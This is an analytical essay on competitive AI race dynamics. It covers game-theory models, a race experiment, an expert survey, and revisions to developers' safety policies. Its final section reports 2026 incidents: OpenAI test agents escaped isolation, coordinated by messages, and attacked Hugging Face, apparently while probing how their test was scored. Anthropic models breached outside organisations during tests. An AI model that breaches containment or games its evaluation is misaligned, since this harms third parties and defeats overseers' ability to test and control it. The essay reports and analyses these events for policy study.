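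In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow down is useless even if both companies believe it, because a company that trusts its rival to slow down still does better by racing. Someone has to change the payoffs, as a regulator could by reliably fining a company 30 for racing. In the coordination game, good evidence that the other company is slowing would be enough to make a company slow down too. The statements by Hassabis and Amodei fit both games, because companies in both prefer slowing together to racing together. It would have been more revealing to ask them whether they would stay slow if their rivals had paused and nobody could see what they were doing.

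The same table can describe two countries that share the danger of losing control over AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds two older dangers for the United States and China: being overtaken and starting a war.

A greater danger doesn't always discourage developers from racing. If developer A is sure that developer B will race, A faces the same catastrophe whether or not it races too, so the size of the danger doesn't affect its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the winner gains a sizeable advantage. However large the risk is, the players race as if it did not exist.

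This changes if A's own racing adds to the danger. Suppose one racing company creates a 50% risk and two create a 90% risk. If its rival races, racing is then worth 5 to A and slowing down is worth 10, so a purely selfish company would slow down without any agreement. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could similarly lead countries to a moratorium. *Against racing to AGI* sets out a prisoner's dilemma and disputes it, partly on the grounds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The table leaves out this effect of one side's choice on the other's.

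### Giving up safety to win

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a capability, which is how quickly it could develop the technology without precautions. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner causes a disaster, every team gets a utility of zero.

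The model also includes enmity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI turns out safe. At 0, a safe AI is worth as much to the losers as to the winner, while at 1 a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.3. With full enmity, the follower will accept almost any risk to win. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can overtake it by choosing just under 0.5. The leader can be sure of winning only if it lowers its safety level to 0.3, because the follower would then need a level below zero to overtake it. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70%, even though the leader wins and the follower builds nothing.

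If enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.6 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. Overtaking would give the follower a 0.3 chance of success, while staying behind gives it a 0.6 chance of a result worth half as much to it, so the two options are worth the same. The risk of disaster falls from 70% to 40%, although nobody's technology has changed.

Extra teams tend to raise the risk because they narrow the gap between the top two. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At full enmity, the smaller gap raises the average risk from 67% to 83%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and enmity are most dangerous when taking risks matters more than skill.

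They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Two teams that know they are level will push each other to abandon safety precautions entirely, while teams that are unsure of their position keep some in place. But a team that learns it has a large lead can be careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, likewise found that learning about rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects in races between states. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning.

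In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams choose once and cannot respond to what others do. The model shows how rivalry can erode safety, but it doesn't represent time, so it can't show how much a race shortens development.

### A model with a calendar

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure that time in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan models a takeoff period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and each company chooses a share, x, for capability research and keeps it constant throughout the period.

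The total computing power doubles every six months, whatever the company does with it. Using four times as much of it for research doubles the pace of progress, and better models make research ten times as fast by the end of the period. At a research share of 50%, the takeoff lasts 18 months. For any other share, its length T in months follows from this formula:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% ÷ x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

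If a company halves its research share to 25%, the square root is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828. The right-hand side is then 3.586, so T is 22.1 months. Halving research delays arrival by only about four months because the slower company has more computing power by the time it reaches each later stage.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Part of it comes from having a model of a given capability in use, which adds risk every month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, which adds risk with every gain in capability. Safety research reduces both parts. In Gan's baseline, a year of it cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been.

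H is the total hazard over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a P of about 11%. Gan sets H at 1.39 for a takeoff at full speed, which makes P 75%. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months, when the companies pass through the second half of the capability range.

Delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means more months with dangerous models in use. The "value of a month" is the net effect:

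V = H′(x) ÷ τ(x)

Here H′(x) is the extra hazard from a small increase in research, and τ(x) is the number of months that the increase saves. At a research share of 50%, V is 8.3% a month, so one more month of delay lowers H by about 0.083. That would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to roughly 73%.

### Why a company refuses a worthwhile delay

A month's delay costs a racing company about 2.75%. Waiting longer for its reward costs 0.25% at Gan's discount rate. The lower chance of winning commercial leadership, which is worth half of the industry's final value, costs about another 2.5%.

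Slowing down also benefits the company, since a catastrophe would wipe out its own stake. But with three companies, each one's research contributes only a third of the total hazard, so slowing down alone removes only a third of V. The delay is worth it only if V is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. The other two thirds of the benefit would go to its rivals. This is the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk from one developer's speed that falls on others.

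Under a common rule, all three companies slow down together, so no company's chance of winning changes and the full benefit of the month counts. The delay is then worth it whenever V exceeds the 0.25% loss from waiting. A racing company therefore needs a benefit 33 times as large before it will accept the same month's delay.

For any number of companies N, with discount rate r, Gan writes the two conditions as:

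racing: V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

common rule: V = r

The term π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize. Gan chose κ so that the racing companies would pick a research share of 50%. With that value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

| Arrangement | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
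|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it causes | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 37-month figure comes from putting 3.1% into the arrival formula. A research share of 0.06% nearly halts research, and the companies still finish only because their computing power doubles more than eleven times in 69 months, to nearly 3,000 times its starting level. Gan assumes this growth, but a company that had almost stopped its research might see less reason to keep buying chips. A government would probably find the 12-month limit easier to defend, but that limit would achieve less than half of the possible reduction in risk.

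Gan also asks how much of the race comes from the prize and how much from the hazard externality. Removing the prize first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, about 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing the externality first leaves the prize responsible for only 39% of the gap, and the average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the effects multiply. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger treats every advantage of speed as three times as important. Both causes matter, but their shares depend heavily on the probability of catastrophe at full speed, which nobody knows. If it is 25% instead of 75%, the prize's average share falls to 44%.

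### Restraint, openness and audits

If one of the three companies cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to only 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. A voluntary promise by all three to slow down would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Complete openness would work much better. If every company published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain a lead by racing. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so no company could enjoy the full benefit of speed while leaving most of the danger to others. They would choose the same pace as under a common rule. Gan admits that real publication falls far short of this. It comes late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals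 can read it too. Letting outsiders check how much a company spends on safety would not have the same effect as publishing capability findings, because companies could still gain by getting ahead.

For the same reason, audits do not end the race. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six companies volunteered for safety controls and outside audits in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed, so a company that passes its audit still gains as much as before by arriving early.

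Audits could still help. If they led every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, slightly better than the result of one company's near-total restraint. But the companies would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers, because safer development would make speed less risky for them. If they kept the same safety share and followed a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%.

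Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If the research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same pace, the probability would fall to 63%. But the companies would speed up, so the probability would fall only to 66%.

### How much weight Gan's numbers can bear

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, as is the assumption that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. The first two come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also estimated that strict safety-case rules would cut the probability to about 40%. Gan calls the resulting numbers illustrative. They show how much difference a common rule would make under these assumptions, but they aren't evidence that the assumptions are correct.

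In some settings, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, in which companies put 50% of their computing power into research. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces that share. A short takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so moving faster reduces exposure more. With κ at its original value, companies race even harder and put 95% of their computing power into research. The calibration also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the hazard externality then push companies above 50% even without a prize.

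Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, below that limit. These aren't quite comparable to Gan's probability, which assumes a full-speed takeoff and should therefore be higher. Even so, someone who agrees with the median researcher can't use the model's split between the prize and the externality.

The results depend even more on how the model treats safety research. In the baseline, half of safety learning happens over time without dedicated computing power. If safety knowledge didn't grow at all, delay would only add months of exposure, and companies wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, and leaves out revenue from customers and losses to people outside the companies. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code,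 though the arrival formula and the conditions for delay are simple enough to check by hand.

### When rivals can restrain each other

In Gan's model, each company picks one research share and sticks to it, so no company can reward a rival for slowing down or punish one for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety advances at a constant rate g, below the companies' top speed of 1. A disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits can happen only when the leading company's capability is above the safety level.

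Each company's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's rises. A company that races gains 1 − g more capability in each period than one that keeps pace with safety. If both race, the extra growth in each one's profit is (1 − g)(α − β). Fudenberg and Koh condense the risk from racing into a single "effective hazard". If this hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), an arrangement in which both companies always keep pace with safety can't last. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, constant racing can't last, because a company would gain by slowing at least briefly, even against a rival that never slows.

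With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. An effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them, so both racing and pacing are stable. Each company would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. The distance between the limits is (1 − g)β, so this trap exists only because one company's progress hurts the other.

Below the lower limit, if both companies start level with the safety threshold, each would rather they both race than both pace, so neither would want a treaty binding them both to pace. Premise 3 is then false, because competition isn't making them go faster than they would together. The public could still be in serious danger, since Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits. A government would have to act on behalf of everyone else, and couldn't expect the companies to welcome that, even privately.

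Companies are more likely to keep pace with safety, rather than race ahead of it, when safety progresses faster and when they are more patient. If the leading company is only slightly ahead of safety, it may pause and let its rival catch up, after which both keep pace with safety. If safety is far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting and races on, even in cases where pacing would have worked if the companies had done it from the start. Companies that agree to pace only after danger is obvious may find that the agreement is no longer in their interest.

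Fudenberg and Koh then let companies hide their most advanced models until release. Suppose safety advances at half of top speed and a rival sees new models six months late. A company that cheats can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone notices, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then starts racing. At intermediate levels of risk, companies can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Their reports would make it harder to race in secret.

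This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information made races more dangerous. But in their model, each team makes only one choice, after learning how capable a rival is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies learn what a rival is doing and can respond. An evaluator who reported only that two companies were equally capable might make both nervous, while one who also confirmed that neither was speeding up could calm them.

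Even learning quickly what a rival is doing can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company can't restart once it has stopped. If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes self-enforcing and disaster is certain. If they learn quickly, each can wait for the other to stop first, and if both wait, both keep racing.

The result depends on trust, meaning how likely each company thinks its rival is to ever stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster, while at moderate levels they might stop immediately or never. At those moderate levels, faster detection can at first rule out an immediate stop, because companies lose little by waiting, and then make it possible again once detection is quick enough. Companies would therefore need to agree in advance on who stops first, or to stop together.

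### Adding competitors, resources or rules

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Gan gets a similar result from a model in which each new company brings its own computing power. In Gan's baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Agreement between such different models makes the result somewhat more credible, although both assume that companies that arrive early get a disproportionate share of the rewards.

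Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of companies above which companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that number, each company can expect to gain by reaching AGI. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit companies that stayed out, so they "may as well participate". The same logic applies to the last two rows of the payoff table. By this reasoning, an executive who warns about AI while spending billions on it, and who asks for rules that bind everyone, may be consistent.

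More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on its danger changes at the same critical number of companies. When there are few companies, extra resources can go toward more safety work, so a limit on computing power could make AGI more dangerous. Gan's model can't test this because it fixes the share of resources that goes to safety.

The models differ on what happens when one company slows down. In the Harris School account, a company that credibly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too, leaving everyone better off. In Gan's model with three companies, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have anyway, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline puts the prize exactly at that threshold. A company hoping to lead by example would need to know whether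 the actual prize is above or below it.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can either speed up or delay the release of AI. Companies may release it too early to gain a first-mover advantage, especially when their technologies are similar, but they may also hold back to learn for free from a rival's experiments. Holding back is plausible for ordinary products, where a competitor's failure is useful information. That is little reassurance about a do-or-die point, where nobody could use the lesson from a failure.

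*To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, examines when rules would improve the outcome of such a race. In its model, developers work through a number of rounds to reach a dominant position. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and move more slowly, while unsafe ones move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their own gains. The paper uses an evolutionary method, in which developers copy whatever seems to work for others instead of calculating a best strategy.

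In this model, safety rules help only when the chance of a setback from unsafe work falls in a middle range. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the race is short, and the burden of precautions is small compared with the prize, that range is about 33% to 78%. Developers then cut corners even though they would do better as a group if all of them were safe. Above 78%, they choose safety without being required to. Below 33%, the faster progress is worth more than the occasional failure, so forcing everyone to be careful does harm. In long races, under some conditions, society gains by encouraging developers to take more risk.

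This is a useful warning against regulating every AI product in the same way. But it mostly concerns a setback that an unsafe developer brings on itself, and its measure of social benefit is the developers' own success. If a failure can kill people who never entered the race, a 33% chance is far too high to ignore.

### What would break these models

Most of these models assume that competitors agree about the danger, but real companies disagree. Suppose in the payoff table that A believes racing carries a 50% risk and B believes it carries a 10% risk. B races whatever A does. A would have slowed down alongside a cautious rival, but since B is certain to race, A races too. One optimistic company is enough to prevent coordination. Better monitoring of A and B wouldn't help, but evidence that changed B's mind about the danger would.

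The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker pursuing its own payoff. But employees can refuse, founders can care about things other than profit, and executives can misjudge what a rival will do. These differences can slow a race or speed it up. If staff won't work on a reckless project, a company gains less by racing than the models assume. If a chief executive is convinced that only his own company can be trusted with powerful AI, coming second is worse for him than the lost revenue alone would make it. This is much like high enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*.

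The benefit of delay depends on what safety researchers can learn during it. In Gan's baseline, knowledge grows at a steady rate throughout the takeoff. But if the crucial problems appear only in more capable models, researchers learn little from an early delay and much more from a late one. A rule that slowed companies early could then waste most of the extra time. This difference between early and late delay is why Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 but makes sense now.

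Finally, the incentive to race depends on whether the first developer to arrive keeps an advantage. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start cuts the research share from 50% to 8% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Doubling it raises the research share to 95% and the probability of catastrophe to 81%. Rivals can shorten a lead by distillation, training a model on a stronger one's outputs, and customers can switch. If AI market leads fade within months, companies have much less reason to race than the baseline implies, though they may not believe this until one of them slows down and keeps its customers.

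## Evidence that rivalry weakens safety work

The models so far rest on assumptions about how competitors would behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simplified race for money and recorded how they behaved. Han had earlier led the work on when regulation helps such a race.

### An AI race with real players

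Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant ran an imaginary company and competed against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice.

Players moved forward one step if they chose Safe and one and a half if they chose Unsafe. Choosing Unsafe also earned more tokens each round. Two Safe players got 1 token each, and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player got 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4. Whoever had gone furthest by the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games lasted nine rounds on average.

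Only a player who won or tied risked losing their earnings from the race. If that player had chosen Unsafe in every round, the chance of losing them all was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved that chance. The table, calculated from these rules, shows a player's average earnings in tokens if each player sticks to one choice throughout.

| Player | Rival | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
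|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At a 10% risk, two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so racing is rational. At 60% and 90%, two Safe players earn much more than two Unsafe ones. At 90%, a player who beats a Safe rival by racing keeps about 12 tokens on average, compared with 59 from sharing the prize.

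From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the risk was 10%, and about 56% when it was 60% or 90%. They did not play more safely at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that they would. A separate gambling task, meant to measure each person's appetite for risk, also did not predict who would play Unsafe.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after participants had behaved differently from their original model. The difference between that group and the others is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions that account for participants' characteristics. (One caption in the paper reports the difference the wrong way round.)

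The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis, not planned in advance, of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe and the rival had chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were 84% higher than if both had chosen Safe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

Falling behind had a smaller effect, which depended on what both players had just done. The next table shows the effect of being one step further behind, calculated from the coefficients in the fullest version of the analysis.

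| Choices in the previous round | Change in the player's odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | up 34% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | up 8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | down 16% |
| Both Unsafe | down 19% |

Lagging players turned to Unsafe more often after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the analysis excludes first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point in the opposite direction, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again. These results therefore do not establish that falling behind drives unsafe development. The evidence for the copying effect is stronger, though it also narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had planned.

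Many participants may also have chosen almost at random. The 56% rate is close to the 50% that random choice would produce, and it didn't fall when the maximum risk rose to 90%. In the version of Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation of the game that best fitted the data, earnings had very little influence on people's choices.

This result is hard to apply to AI companies, mainly because every participant had a rival. The experiment varied the danger but not the competition, so it can't show how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe without a rival. A direct test would need a second group playing for the same prize against a clock instead. The players also risked only their small winnings, whereas a frontier developer's mistake could hurt people who never entered the race. Unlike the players, a company has lawyers, regulators, a reputation to protect and engineers who can object.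 Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits.

The game suggests that people can end up matching each other's risks without any special taste for risk. Players were also more likely to choose Safe after seeing a rival do so. Fudenberg and Koh's model of companies that watch and restrain each other relies on this kind of response. A laboratory game can show that people are capable of it, but not that a board of directors would respond the same way.

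### What experts expect from the race

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

Participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 68 claimed expertise in "competitive dynamics". For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming that those institutions would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk.

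Experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if no new precautions are taken, and a 7% chance with pragmatic precautions. Few other risks fell as far. The experts may think the race is fairly easy to calm, or the drop may be large because the initial figure was high. Saeri and colleagues say their study design can't separate these explanations.

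A catastrophe in this survey means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as authoritarian rule becoming locked in. Humanity could recover from many of these, so 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance of a decisive point.

The figure also does not test whether competition weakens safety. The survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems", so an expert who doubted that connection could say so only by giving a low severity rating. The result is still useful as a measure of how worried specialists are about a harmful race.

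The 95% interval for the group's average of 16.6% runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, but individual opinions were much further apart. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were.

The written reasons show some of this disagreement. One expert expected companies to release models even when they knew that serious harm was likely, as car and chemical companies had done. Another thought that developers could cool the race with "a little bit of coordination", for example through a jointly owned insurance company that policed its members. This expert argued that each developer has a selfish reason to want this, because one AI accident on the scale of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident could turn the public against them all, but was less sure about races between countries. When everyone on the panel could choose three main worries from the full list,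 competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices.

The panel probably leans towards concern. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly, of whom 163 took part, and found the rest through public sign-up and professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a proven record do. Only nine participants worked at frontier AI companies, where they might have seen a competitor's launch change a testing schedule. Han, who co-wrote the race experiment, is also listed as an author on the Delphi study, and many of the study's listed authors served on its panel.

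### Months of testing become days

Grey and Segerie list competitive pressure among their "risk amplifiers" and say it pushes companies to deploy systems before testing them properly. The most direct evidence concerns OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

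OpenAI tested GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, for six months. Testers of its o3 model in 2025 had only days, and people involved described the work as less thorough and short of resources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who said the company wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. This account is more useful than general warnings about a race because it links a cut in safety work to named competitors. But it is second-hand, its sources are anonymous, and testers may not know why executives chose the launch date.

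Some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A team with only a few days to test would have released the model before finding them.

OpenAI explains its shorter testing times mainly by better methods. Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling models that could cause severe harm. The framework combines automated tests with in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. When a journalist asked about the shorter testing times, a spokesperson pointed to this framework. Automation could save time, since a computer can run a set of questions in an afternoon that would take a human team weeks.

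OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* also describes giving outside evaluators early versions of a model, some with fewer safeguards, and letting several organisations read the model's reasoning. It presents this access as a way to probe what a model can do. Good access makes each day of testing more productive. But automated tests mostly check for dangers people have already thought of, and the GPT-4 discovery suggests that people need time to find the others.

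Even if the testing did get worse, rivalry may not be the only reason. GPT-4 and o3 came out two years apart, and OpenAI changed a lot in that time. Windows Central reports that Jan Leike, who had led alignment at the company, left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders over safety and said that products had taken priority. A company with impatient customers and investors might rush a product out even without competitors. But this pressure is hard to separate from rivalry, because investors are impatient partly because they fear a competitor will take the market.

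### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The new Preparedness Framework also contained a provision about competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions. The company must:

- rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
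- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI's stated reason is to respond to shifts in the "frontier landscape". This makes some sense for misuse, because someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will go to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. Once such a model is on the market, strict safeguards elsewhere prevent less harm. The argument is much weaker for misalignment, because each additional company running agents that might escape its control adds a new danger.

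The provision also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on some scale, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. The fourth condition alone would allow OpenAI to drop to 4. The third might prevent that, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. The requirement to announce any adjustment is probably the best protection, since outsiders could then challenge the change.

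The same revision also narrowed the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of capability, the first of which is biology and chemistry. Competition might have encouraged this change, but a company could also narrow its rules to focus on the most lethal dangers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

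OpenAI's provision permitting weaker safeguards shows that it expected competition to put pressure on its safety rules and decided in advance to allow itself to relax them. The provision is not evidence that OpenAI has weakened any safeguards.

Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor described the change as a way to avoid slowing development (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

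A pledge to pause is most useful in a close race, when the temptation to continue is strongest. Under the new condition, Anthropic's promise no longer applies in such a race.

The simplest explanation for Anthropic dropping the pledge is that it thought that if it paused alone, it would lose its place and the danger would stay roughly the same, which is the reasoning in premise 3. It might also have found its own thresholds too vague to use, and METR's later doubts about whether Anthropic had crossed one suggest that this is a real problem. Or it might have become more confident in its safeguards. But neither of these reasons explains an exception that depends on a competitor's position.

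Saeri and colleagues cite the dropped pledge as a case of self-regulation that may fail. They also cite Coggins and colleagues (2025), who concluded that OpenAI's 2025 framework does not guarantee any particular safety practice. Anthropic's new policy, however, relies on risk reports and published safety roadmaps, and METR has reviewed part of one risk report. The public may therefore learn more about Anthropic's risks than before, but have less assurance that the company will stop when it finds one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused work or held back models in 2026, even though their written promises are weaker.

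### How close the race is

Premise 3 requires rivals to be close enough that a developer could lose its lead by delaying, and recent results suggest that they are. In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on an index that combines many tests (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

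The lead also changed on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July and, under its standard conditions, GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September. A developer that had spent three more months testing its July model would have launched it when it was already far behind.

Other measures give a steadier picture. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI models held the record in March 2023, December 2024, August 2025 and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September page on GPT-6 Astra. Those four dates don't show who led in between, but they suggest that a company can lose the top place for a while and regain it. If so, a delay of a few months does a company less harm than executives fear.

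If rivalry shortens testing, companies should test for less time as the gap to their competitors narrows. OpenAI's record fits this prediction. It had a clear lead when it spent six months testing GPT-4, and several strong rivals when it gave testers days with o3. However, two models from one company are far too few to establish a trend.

### When models under test reached the outside world

In 2026, models that developers were testing or training broke into real organisations. If haste caused these incidents, they would be the best evidence that racing already does harm, so it matters what else could explain each one.

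The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, took place on 11–13 July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, not to steal the answers.

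The main evidence that haste played a part is that OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents. By then the victim had already gone public. A company that had put more effort into monitoring would probably have noticed 70,000 messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. Developers in a race have less time to build such monitoring, because it doesn't make their models any better.

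But the incident happened during a test of how dangerous OpenAI's models were, so it isn't simply a case of a company skipping its safety tests. The models' new capabilities explain the outcome at least as well as rivalry does. A test environment that could hold earlier models may not hold hundreds of agents working together, and nobody had much experience with that. METR's finding about what the agents were trying to do doesn't show why the barriers were too weak. To establish that, investigators would need to know whether staff had warned about the environment and whether a deadline had stopped anyone from fixing it.

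Anthropic's incidents look more like ordinary mistakes. On 30 July, the company disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the tests and that code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

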